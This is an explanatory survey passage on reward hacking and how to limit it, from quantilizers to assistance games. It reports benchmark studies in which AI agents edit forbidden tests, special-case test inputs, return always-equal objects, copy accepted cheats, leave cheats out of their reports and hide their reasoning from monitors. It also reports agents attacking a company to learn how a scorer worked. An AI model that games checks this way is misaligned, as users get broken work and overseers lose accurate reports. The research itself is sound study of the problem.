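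The sketch still includes a part that scores predicted outcomes, so it looks like the design Turner rejects. A commenter pointed out that nearly any agent chooses plans that some part of it rates highly, but far fewer agents make the high rating itself their goal, like a person who cares only about feeling satisfied. Turner agreed that he objected only to the second kind. A simple way to tell the two kinds apart is to offer an agent the plan it would rate highest of all possible plans. An agent that wants high ratings should accept it at once, while an agent that wants diamonds should suspect that something is wrong with the plan.

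### What the critics replied

Turner's critics accepted that a planner might exploit its evaluator's mistakes but doubted that his alternative, an agent with values of its own, was safer. They argued that any useful AI system has to act on plans that some process has strongly selected, and that strong selection is dangerous wherever it is slightly off target. An agent that learned the wrong values would pursue the wrong thing just as hard, without having to fool an evaluator. Suppose the developers reward the system for showing them diamonds, and one day they reward it for a picture that they mistake for a real diamond. It may come to value pictures of diamonds, or it may learn to value clear, pretty stones and stockpile quartz.

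On this view, both designs require developers to judge a system's behaviour accurately. If they can't, they will reward the wrong things in training and produce the wrong values. The same ability also gives them much of what they need for a reliable evaluator.

Turner's side answered that the two designs need very different amounts of it. An evaluator used in training has to judge correctly only what the system actually does, and only until the system can protect its own values, whereas an evaluator that a planner maximises has to judge correctly every plan the planner could think of. This is a real advantage for Turner's design, but smaller than it sounds, because a few early mistakes may be enough to teach the wrong value, and the developers may not find out until the system is too capable for them to correct easily.

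The critics also doubted that considering only two or three plans at a time offers much protection if the process that proposes them has already selected for high scores. If a network has been trained for a million rounds to propose plans that score well, the training could have done far more selecting than the final choice among three. A planner would be safer if it kept to plans similar to ones people had tried before, but it would be less useful for problems nobody has solved. Plans that haven't been strongly selected are unlikely to be dangerous, but they are also unlikely to be very good.

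Reflecting on its own reasoning protects an agent from misleading plans better than considering only a few plans does. A person who wants to get fit doesn't look for ways to feel fit without exercising, and an agent that wants diamonds has a similar reason to guard against its own mistakes, though it may not prevent them all. Turner discussed the example of a child who reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. People consider few plans and reflect on their own thinking, yet they join cults and fall for financial manias. Turner attributed most such cases to other people who profit from the deception. One critic replied that some people reach crazy beliefs by honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does.

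A planner with an evaluator could benefit from reflection too. A good evaluator would have access to the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan. It could reject any plan that made the planner much more intelligent without also improving the evaluator, and favour plans that corrected the evaluator's weaknesses. This helps only if the corrective plans score higher than every plan that fools the evaluator, and Turner thought developers would fail to meet that condition.

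The longest of these exchanges ended in agreement that neither design was obviously better. The defender of Turner's view still preferred an agent with its own values, because it would help to keep those values intact, while a planner built to get high scores needs an outside restraint for as long as it runs. The critic, if forced to choose, would have chosen the evaluator, because people often don't know what they want. An evaluator can leave open whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give the best score to a plan that helps people decide, while a system that already values diamonds has no such reason to wait. Both thought that being able to read a system's internal reasoning would help a great deal, because developers could then see whether the system expected a plan to score well by producing diamonds or by fooling the evaluator.

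Turner later reread the argument and called it a medium-sized insight that might eventually apply to language models that developers train or prompt to act as agents. The exchange was mostly about very capable systems and left open how much misalignment people could safely accept in a more limited one. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues take up a similar question in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when people who are uncertain about an AI system's values should still delegate decisions to it, and note that researchers have studied this less than how to shape those values.

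## What AI agents do when the task and the score differ

Current AI systems are weaker than the ones Turner and his critics argued about, but researchers can test them. The results depend partly on whether a system computes its objective while it runs. Some robot planners do, scoring every candidate action. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't, and its behaviour comes from its training, its instructions and the tests its work has to pass.

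### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, plans how to move a robot arm to produce the result shown in a picture. Its developers first trained a network on internet video to turn images into long lists of numbers that describe the scene. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how those numbers will change if the arm makes a given movement.

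To use the system, a person supplies a goal image, such as a cup in a new position. The planner converts the current camera image and the goal image into lists, z and z_goal. It generates many candidate movements at random and scores each candidate a by how far its predicted result, P(z, a), is from the goal:

cost(a) = Σ |P(z, a) − z_goal|, summing over all the numbers in the list

The planner keeps the best-scoring candidates, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. The arm makes the best movement the planner found, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again. For longer jobs, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the researchers also supplied intermediate images.

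The robot arm is scored only on how closely the final image matches a goal photograph. A photograph of a cup on a shelf doesn't show how fast the arm should move or whether it may knock someone's hand on the way, so speed and collisions don't affect the score unless they change the final image.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose ideas V-JEPA 2 builds on, wants to add such concerns to the score as extra terms, which he calls guardrails. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks those with the lowest total cost. Designers fix part of that cost in advance, and later training cannot change it. LeCun argues that such an agent would be controllable because it must count the fixed terms every time it chooses.

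Suppose the arm can take a direct path to the goal, with a predicted 2% chance of touching someone's hand, or a detour that ends 3 centimetres short and touches nobody. The task term adds a penalty of 1 point for each centimetre short of the goal, and the guardrail adds 1 point for each percentage point of predicted contact risk. The direct path gets a penalty of 2 and the detour gets 3, so the arm takes the direct path. Doubling the guardrail's weight raises the direct path's penalty to 4, and the arm takes the detour. But if the hand is in a grey glove and the network classifies it as part of the table, the predicted chance of contact is zero, and the arm takes the direct path however large the weight is.

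Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody knows how to write the terms that would make such an agent kind. LeCun's paper contains only a few phrases on the subject, such as rewarding the agent for perceiving joy in people nearby, so Byrnes had to guess at the details. In his version, people label video frames from 1 to 10 for joy, praise, company and pain, a network learns to predict the labels, and the designers freeze that network into the fixed part of the cost. An agent that maximised this score could strap people into beds and keep them on heroin, because they would be close by, joyful and grateful. It could also find that films with certain odd textures get very high scores, and make more of them.

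The frozen network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had labelled, and the agent would search for scenes that the network overrates. LeCun's design has a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future costs, and Byrnes expects the same problem there. He adds that some of the other drives LeCun mentions make an agent harder to control. For example, an agent that avoids "hunger" by keeping its battery charged has a reason to stop people from controlling the power supply.

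Byrnes thinks this problem is unsolved but not impossible, since something in the human brain does produce kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet Byrnes's objections. LeCun also wants the cost closed to outside modification, which prevents tampering but would also keep the designers from correcting a mistake. V-JEPA 2 can't settle the argument, because its score has no social terms and it only moves a robot arm.

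### Where a language model's objective lies

A language-model agent writes its next step, such as a command or a change to a file, one fragment of text at a time. In the usual design, scoring happens earlier, during training, and nothing compares the predicted outcomes of whole plans while the agent works. Wang and colleagues list people's preferences, another model's preferences, and automatic checks such as unit tests as sources of training scores. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Automatic checks depend less on opinion, but they test only the end result, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

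The user then adds instructions, and often more tests. Even the instructions may come from a search for high scores. Wahi mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led an automatic prompt revision to remove correct compliance rules.

When the instructions and the tests agree, an agent's behaviour doesn't show which it would follow if they conflicted, so researchers have deliberately made them conflict.

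### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for programming tasks from two established collections so that no correct program can pass them all. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. The "one-off" version of a task has one wrong expected result, and the "conflicting" version has two tests with different expected results for the same input.

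The researchers told the agents to put the written specification ahead of the tests and not to edit the tests. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so any pass counts as cheating. Agents could read and change the test files, and they had up to ten attempts, receiving a report of the failed tests after each one.

The eight models included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting version. On LiveCodeBench's short, self-contained problems, it cheated only 2.9% of the time in the one-off version. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

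Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which clearly violated their instructions. GPT-5 and o3 also used tricks that didn't change the test files. They wrote special cases for the exact inputs being tested, returned an object that the computer treats as equal to anything, or counted the calls to a function so that the function could give a different answer the second time.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects:

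| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt in place of a loose one | GPT-5 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Looser prompt in place of a strict one | GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 66% |
| Looser prompt in place of a strict one | Claude Opus 4.1 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 50% | 55% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
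| Option to stop and call for a person | o3 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in subtler ways.

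Conflicting instructions probably don't explain all of the cheating. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It was impossible to do both, so an agent that passed the tests had at least done half of what the user asked. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under a second prompt that left out the request to pass the tests. They were still told about every failed test, which suggested that passing mattered. The strictest prompt included instructions to stop, point out any flawed test and not adapt the code to fit it, and o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

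### One more sentence in the prompt

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a one-author company preprint, tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench half of the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, so the rate didn't simply rise or fall with ability. Every cheat was a special case written into the solution to a one-off task. The agents had a command line and only three attempts, so the rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

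Ghosh then repeated 60 of the one-off tasks to test four sentences, each added to Sonnet's instructions on its own. Sonnet cheated on 22 tasks with no added sentence, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 when told that a person would review the work. Adding "This session is recorded" also reduced the number to 6. When told not to special-case the tests, Sonnet cheated on 1 task. The drop in honest passes on the unaltered tasks was too small to measure.

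The notice about recording is the most informative of the four. It prevented most of the cheating without adding anything about what the user wants, so a simple misunderstanding of the task can't fully explain the cheating. The notice may have worked by suggesting a setting where rules matter. If so, Sonnet's respect for a rule depends on cues about the setting, which should worry anyone who relies on the rule alone.

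Ghosh also asked for a final report after each cheat, including 9 that occurred despite the notice about an AI reviewer. The models named the special case in all 55 reports. Sonnet didn't mention it unasked in any of its 47 cheats, and neither did Opus in any of its 5. This is weak evidence that they were hiding it, because both models mostly wrote no visible text while they worked.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

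Agents increasingly work in teams and can read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each programming problem had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade the tricks needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

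Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna were told not to cheat in every case, but they cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

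Once agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The size of the effect varied between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This fits its low cheating rate in Ghosh's study, but it may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites 2026 work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

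Vaid favors the explanation that acceptance works as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed. The reading was 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap, so the comparison adds little evidence.

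Permission can't explain the 68% who still copied after the audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing one. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy them. Vaid's other explanation, that every correct program failed the faulty test and the teammate's code showed a way to pass, fits better here. Language models readily imitate examples, so some of this behaviour may be imitation rather than a search for a high score.

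Cheating carried over only partly to new problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, with no acceptance labels and one planted cheater per network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

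Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before any approval of the cheat. One unlabelled cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

### When honest work is possible

Honest work cannot pass a faulty test, but most real tasks can be done properly, if with difficulty. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) began as a search for hard tasks for training coding agents. It ran models repeatedly on each task, looked for tasks where the rewards varied widely, and then examined what the agents had done. On hard problems, frontier models tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out, but they rarely tried to cheat on easy ones. The study calls cheating pervasive, but this applies to tasks selected for difficulty, not to ordinary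 programming.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between score and task more directly. Agents build whole systems from scratch, ranging from small text parsers to operating-system kernels of up to 110,000 lines. They can see one set of tests, which serves as the proxy, while the researchers withhold another set that represents the true objective. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 25 points. Such a gap leaves the user with an incomplete program whether or not the agent cheated, since an honest programmer may also overlook cases that the visible tests don't cover.

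Training can create the tendency to cheat as well as reveal it. *SpecBench* cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which a first stage of training, with cheating in 1% of the examples, led to severe cheating in a later stage that rewarded checkable answers.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half of the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. In some submissions, the model hid code that would reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

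The result depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate ability, because a model that cheats could perhaps have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work that it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based that on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR reports that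 the review didn't change its conclusions.)

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. Their most common reason seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

### Whether understanding people is enough

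None of these agents had much trouble understanding what the user wanted, which bears on an argument that began with GPT-4. For years, writers at MIRI had stressed how hard it is to specify human values, using examples such as the flooded workshop in Soares's talk. Then GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should change minds at MIRI, because one part of the problem, writing down the objective, had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He agreed that its researchers had never expected AI to be unable to understand people. But a designer can't rely on a machine's internal understanding, because the machine might not report it honestly, or at all, so the designer needs a function that rates how good any outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was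 on its way to providing one, with judgement close to an average person's. He thought a developer could soon describe an outcome to a model and use its rating as the objective. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that a system would automatically pursue the objective given to it.

MIRI's side replied that this had never been the hard part. Soares had written that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. Yudkowsky objected to how people were using an old essay of his, in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and a device grants the wish literally by throwing her clear. He wrote that the story was about how much detail a machine's preferences would have to contain, which is a separate question from whether a machine could learn that detail.

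Barnett's historical claim is reasonable. Soares presented the terms missing from the broom's objective function as the first difficulty in his talk, and MIRI's papers treated extracting human preferences as a serious task in itself. But Barnett considered the current arguments more important than who had said what ten years earlier.

Other readers objected, as Turner had, that a judge good enough for ordinary requests may fail once a much stronger search looks for its mistakes. Barnett had anticipated this objection and answered that it is unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay described capturing the judgements a person would make, which are all in the person's head.

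The coding experiments support Barnett on comprehension. In all 55 cases of cheating in Ghosh's study, the model accurately described the special case when asked. An agent that edits a test it was told to leave alone has disobeyed even the literal instruction, so the problem isn't an overly literal reading, as it was with Mickey's broom. Looking back a year later, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, which may well be true of most requests but was not true of GPT-5 on most of the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

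These results fit MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, although "doesn't care" is too simple. If GPT-5 were indifferent to its instructions, a clearer prompt could hardly have cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. GPT-5 behaves more like a system with several learned tendencies, such as obeying instructions, passing tests and imitating examples, whose relative strength changes with the context. Vaid's sentence about acceptance and Ghosh's notices shifted the balance in opposite directions.

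Most of these experiments didn't test whether a model's judgement stays reliable when an agent is optimising for its approval. Zhong and colleagues did try language models as monitors, but the agents weren't trying to evade them. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor caught each cheat with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, an agent that tried ten different cheats would get at least one past it 98.7% of the time.

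Vaid describes a more direct test by Baker and colleagues in 2025. A monitor that read agents' written reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The monitor became much less useful once it was a training target, as with the reward models that OpenAI had measured in 2022.

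This favours the objection about maximisation over Barnett's reply, since even human-level judgement may fail under such a search. The evidence is still indirect, because a monitor for cheating in code has a narrower task than a general judge of outcomes, and none of these researchers maximised a frontier model's verdict on how good an outcome is, as Barnett's proposal would involve.

Lower cheating rates in future models would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because developers who notice cheating would probably notice something worse. If later models show much less cheating, METR might become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't show whether models cheat less or hide it better, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's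 internal systems to find out.

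## Searching less hard and treating the objective as uncertain

Developers who can't write a faultless objective can still change how a planner uses a faulty one. They can make it search less hard for a high score, or limit how far it departs from behaviour they already trust. They can also make it treat the stated objective as evidence about what they want, so it can remain uncertain about cases they never considered. All of these methods give up some possible gains.

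### Accepting the first plan that is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for how he thought people and firms actually choose. They set a standard, look at alternatives one at a time and take the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might set a minimum of $300,000 and accept the first offer that meets it. Simon's reason was that nobody has the time or information to find the best alternative.

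A satisficing planner stops at "good enough", so it doesn't need an extreme plan, but it may still choose one because the standard applies only to the score. Suppose Mickey's broom accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of a full cauldron. Pouring four buckets meets that standard, but so does pouring all day, which floods the workshop half of the time. A satisficer may even choose the same plan as a maximiser, if that plan meets the standard. The choice depends on which acceptable plan the planner finds first, and an efficient search algorithm may find an extreme one before an ordinary one.

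The rule is much safer when the planner draws ordinary alternatives in random order. With the earlier evaluator, one answer in 10,000 is defective but gets the top score. A planner that accepts the first answer scoring above 2 gets a defective one only 0.4% of the time, and its choice is worth 2.3 on average, compared with −1.7 for picking the best of 10,000. But if the standard rises to 4, 76% of accepted answers are defective, because only about one sound answer in 32,000 scores that high.

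### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that uses random draws to guarantee a limit on harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, illustrates the problem using the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's "quantilizer" needs a trusted source of plans, such as a record of what human traders do. It ranks these plans by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the source produces each. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.01, each of the top ten has a 10% chance of being picked.

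In this example, the probability of a top plan rises from 0.1% to 10%. No plan's probability can ever rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so for any kind of harm:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance of choosing such a plan. The chance is that high only if all the dangerous plans are in the top 1%. This limit holds however wrong the stated objective is, because its derivation assumes nothing about the scores. A maximiser choosing from the same plans would cause a crash every time if a dangerous plan scored highest.

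A quantilizer's plans score lower on average than the best plan a full search would find. If scores follow the standard normal distribution, plans in the top 1% average 2.7, while the best of a million averages 4.9. A forum post, *explained simply quantilizers*, suggests choosing the fraction, q, according to how much risk one can accept. That requires knowing how often the trusted source produces a harmful plan. If the rate is one in a million, q = 0.01 keeps the risk to at most one in 10,000. If the rate is one in 50,000, the same limit requires q = 0.2. Being 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million would require checking about three million plans without finding a harmful one.

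Best-of-n selection offers similar protection. Choosing the best of n random answers raises the probability of any one answer by at most a factor of n, so a search over 1,000 answers has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. If a defect affects one answer in 10,000, the chance of choosing a defective answer is at most 10%, and in the earlier example it was 9.5%.

### Repeated use and poor sources

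The guarantee covers a single draw. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a one-in-ten-thousand risk per decision gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Sampling from the trusted source alone would give a 1% chance over the same number of decisions. If a thousand copies of the system each make one decision a day, they reach 10,000 decisions in ten days.

The risk grows faster when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it requires two actions in a row, and the trusted source takes each once in a thousand times, so both occur once in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of each action to one in ten, and of the disaster to one in a hundred. If it drew the whole two-step plan at once, the probability of the disaster would be at most one in ten thousand. But the developer would then need a trusted source of complete plans, and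 would have to accept that few plans are good at every step.

A poor source weakens the method in other ways. If the source does serious harm once in a hundred times, q = 0.01 provides no protection. A source can also be safe but rarely useful. If biologists working as they do now would find a particular cure once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, which raises the limit on harm a billionfold. A model that imitates people may also make rare mistakes unlike anything people do, so a clean human record doesn't show that the model is safe.

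### Penalties for leaving a base policy

The KL penalty that developers use when they train language models is a softer limit. It keeps a model close to a base policy, which is usually its original behaviour. The best policy under the penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(λ × score)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the planner follows the base policy unchanged, and it acts more like a maximiser as λ grows.

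Suppose half of the base policy's plans are worth 0, nearly all the others are worth 1, and the score is accurate for both. The remaining one plan in a million scores 10 but is actually worth −100.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the bad plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 9,000 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 99% | 9.92 | −99 |

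A little pressure helps because it shifts probability towards the better half of the plans. True value peaks when λ is about 0.6. When λ is 1, the bad plan is still unlikely, but the expected loss from it more than cancels the gain, even though the average score keeps rising.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do better here. It can make no plan more than 100 times as likely, so it would choose the bad plan once in 10,000 draws and average 0.99. The penalty sets no such limit, so a plan with a large enough score can become likely despite it. Heavy-tailed errors make the penalty fail for the same reason. If scores are capped to lie between 0 and 1, optimizing with the penalty can make no plan more than e^λ times as likely, which is about 100 times when λ is 4.6.

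Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited amount of optimisation helps in a much more general setting. Their base policy picks at random among the policies that would look best to someone who knows nothing about either the environment or the designer's preferences. They show that some proxy, optimised with some positive amount of pressure, does better than this base policy, however tight the limit on how much information the proxy can carry about those preferences. This requires only that the base policies sometimes differ in true value.

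Their separate information bound implies, under strong assumptions, that fully maximising a proxy that carries too little information does worse than the base policy. Together, the two results mean that some limited amount of optimisation beats both none and full optimisation, which the researchers call "Goldilocks' Law".

The theorem doesn't give a way to find that pressure or the size of the gain. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a developer's existing proxy may not be suitable. A little pressure helps if higher-scoring base policies also tend to be truly better, and a developer can check this on a sample. Finding the peak is harder because, in the table, it depends on the true value of a plan that comes up once in a million draws. Marklund and colleagues mention stopping training early as another way to limit a system, but this also requires deciding when to stop.

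### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The strength of a penalty can instead follow from an assumption about how good the proxy is. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations a trusted reference policy encounters. Many rewards fit that assumption, and the paper's "max-min" method looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

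They solve for the worst reward exactly, which gives a minimum for the improvement over the reference policy:

improvement ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²)

G is the gain in average proxy reward. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. Rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy.

Suppose a new policy gains 1 on the proxy and has a divergence of 2. If r is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.46. If r is 0.4, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.52. The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The new policy must also avoid anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation provides no information about those cases.

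Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, ORPO, which lowers the proxy reward by a penalty based on the same divergence. In the table, a score of zero means performance equal to the reference policy's.

| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
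| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min has a better worst case than ORPO on all five tasks, but a lower true reward on three. The worst-case result is unsurprising because max-min trains for it. ORPO has an advantage in the true-reward comparison because its tuning uses the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The strongest evidence for max-min comes from the pandemic task, where its policy improved on the reference policy and ORPO's ended up worse than the reference.

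The method still needs a value for r, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose one. In the tomato task, the reference policy has a true reward of 5.96 before rescaling. Training with r between 0.2 and 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.7 and 8.2, but r = 0.7 gave 0.16 and r = 0.1 gave 0.13. The researchers suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of cases with known true rewards.

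### Inverse reward design

A designer usually tries out an objective in a few settings and keeps it if the behaviour is good. The objective is then good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but poor evidence about anything absent from them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies this idea in a planner that infers a range of objectives the designer might have intended, based on the stated objective and the settings the designer had in mind.

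The inference uses Bayes' rule and an assumption about designers. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, they are likely to choose a proxy that leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment. In a common version:

P(stated objective | intended objective) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the value, under the intended objective, of the behaviour the stated objective produces in training. β reflects how reliably the designer picks a good proxy.

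The usual example is a robot that crosses open ground to reach a target. Suppose the designer has seen only dirt and grass, and writes an objective that deducts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. In training, the robot therefore takes a route over ten squares of dirt rather than an equally long one over grass.

If the designer actually preferred grass, with the two costs reversed, the robot's trip would be worth −30 to the designer, while the reversed objective would have produced a trip worth −10. With β at 0.25 and only those two objectives to choose from, a designer who preferred grass would have written the stated one only 0.7% of the time. The robot can therefore be fairly sure that dirt is better.

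Now the robot comes to a field of lava, which the designer never thought about and the objective doesn't mention. The direct route crosses two squares of dirt and four of lava, and the detour crosses ten squares of dirt. A planner that takes the stated objective literally scores the direct route at −2 and the detour at −10, so it drives into the lava. Training contained no lava, so every possible value for lava makes the stated objective equally likely, and the robot has learned nothing about it. Suppose it starts with three equally likely values:

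| Value of a lava square to the designer | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | 398 | −10 |
| 0 | −2 | −10 |
| −100 | −402 | −10 |
| Average | −2 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about its objective still crosses the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possibilities, because the good and bad ones cancel out. It takes the detour only if it also avoids risk, for example by comparing the worst case of each route (−402 for the lava, −10 for the detour). *Inverse Reward Design* therefore has the robot avoid states whose value is very uncertain.

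This caution extends to harmless novelties, so a robot that has never seen paving will avoid it as carefully as it avoids lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* reduces the problem by having the system ask the designer to compare candidate reward functions. The caution also depends on the robot recognising that lava is new. If its sensors classify lava as dirt, it will be confident about the value of every square and will drive into the lava.

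The assumption about designers is reasonable when they have tested the objective, as the driving researchers did by trial and error. An objective that the designer never tried out provides much weaker evidence.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design learns from an objective that somebody has already written, whereas in an assistance game the system keeps learning from the person while it works. The game has two players, a person and a robot, who share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot chooses actions it expects the person to value, and treats everything the person does as evidence about the reward function. Unlike Turner's agent, which values diamonds, this robot values whatever the person wants and is unsure what that is.

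Uncertainty about the objective can give a robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Carrying out the plan is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot first proposes the plan to the person, and the person can tell which case applies, they will approve it only when it is good, so proposing it is worth 7 on average. The robot therefore does best by asking, and it has no reason to disable its off switch.

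The result depends on how often the person makes mistakes and on how sure the robot is. With these numbers, asking is better than acting alone as long as the person is wrong less than 46% of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, it gains from asking only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. A robot that is confident for good reasons may then be right to act without asking. But a robot with a poor model of the person can become just as confident and ignore the person when it most needs correction.

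Liu and colleagues note that assistance games can remove the incentive to deceive, because the robot's success depends on the person's true reward. The robot gains nothing by raising a rating without helping the person. In a real system, however, a developer has to program how the robot learns about that reward, and an error there would lead it to pursue the wrong goal.

### Changing the objective along the way

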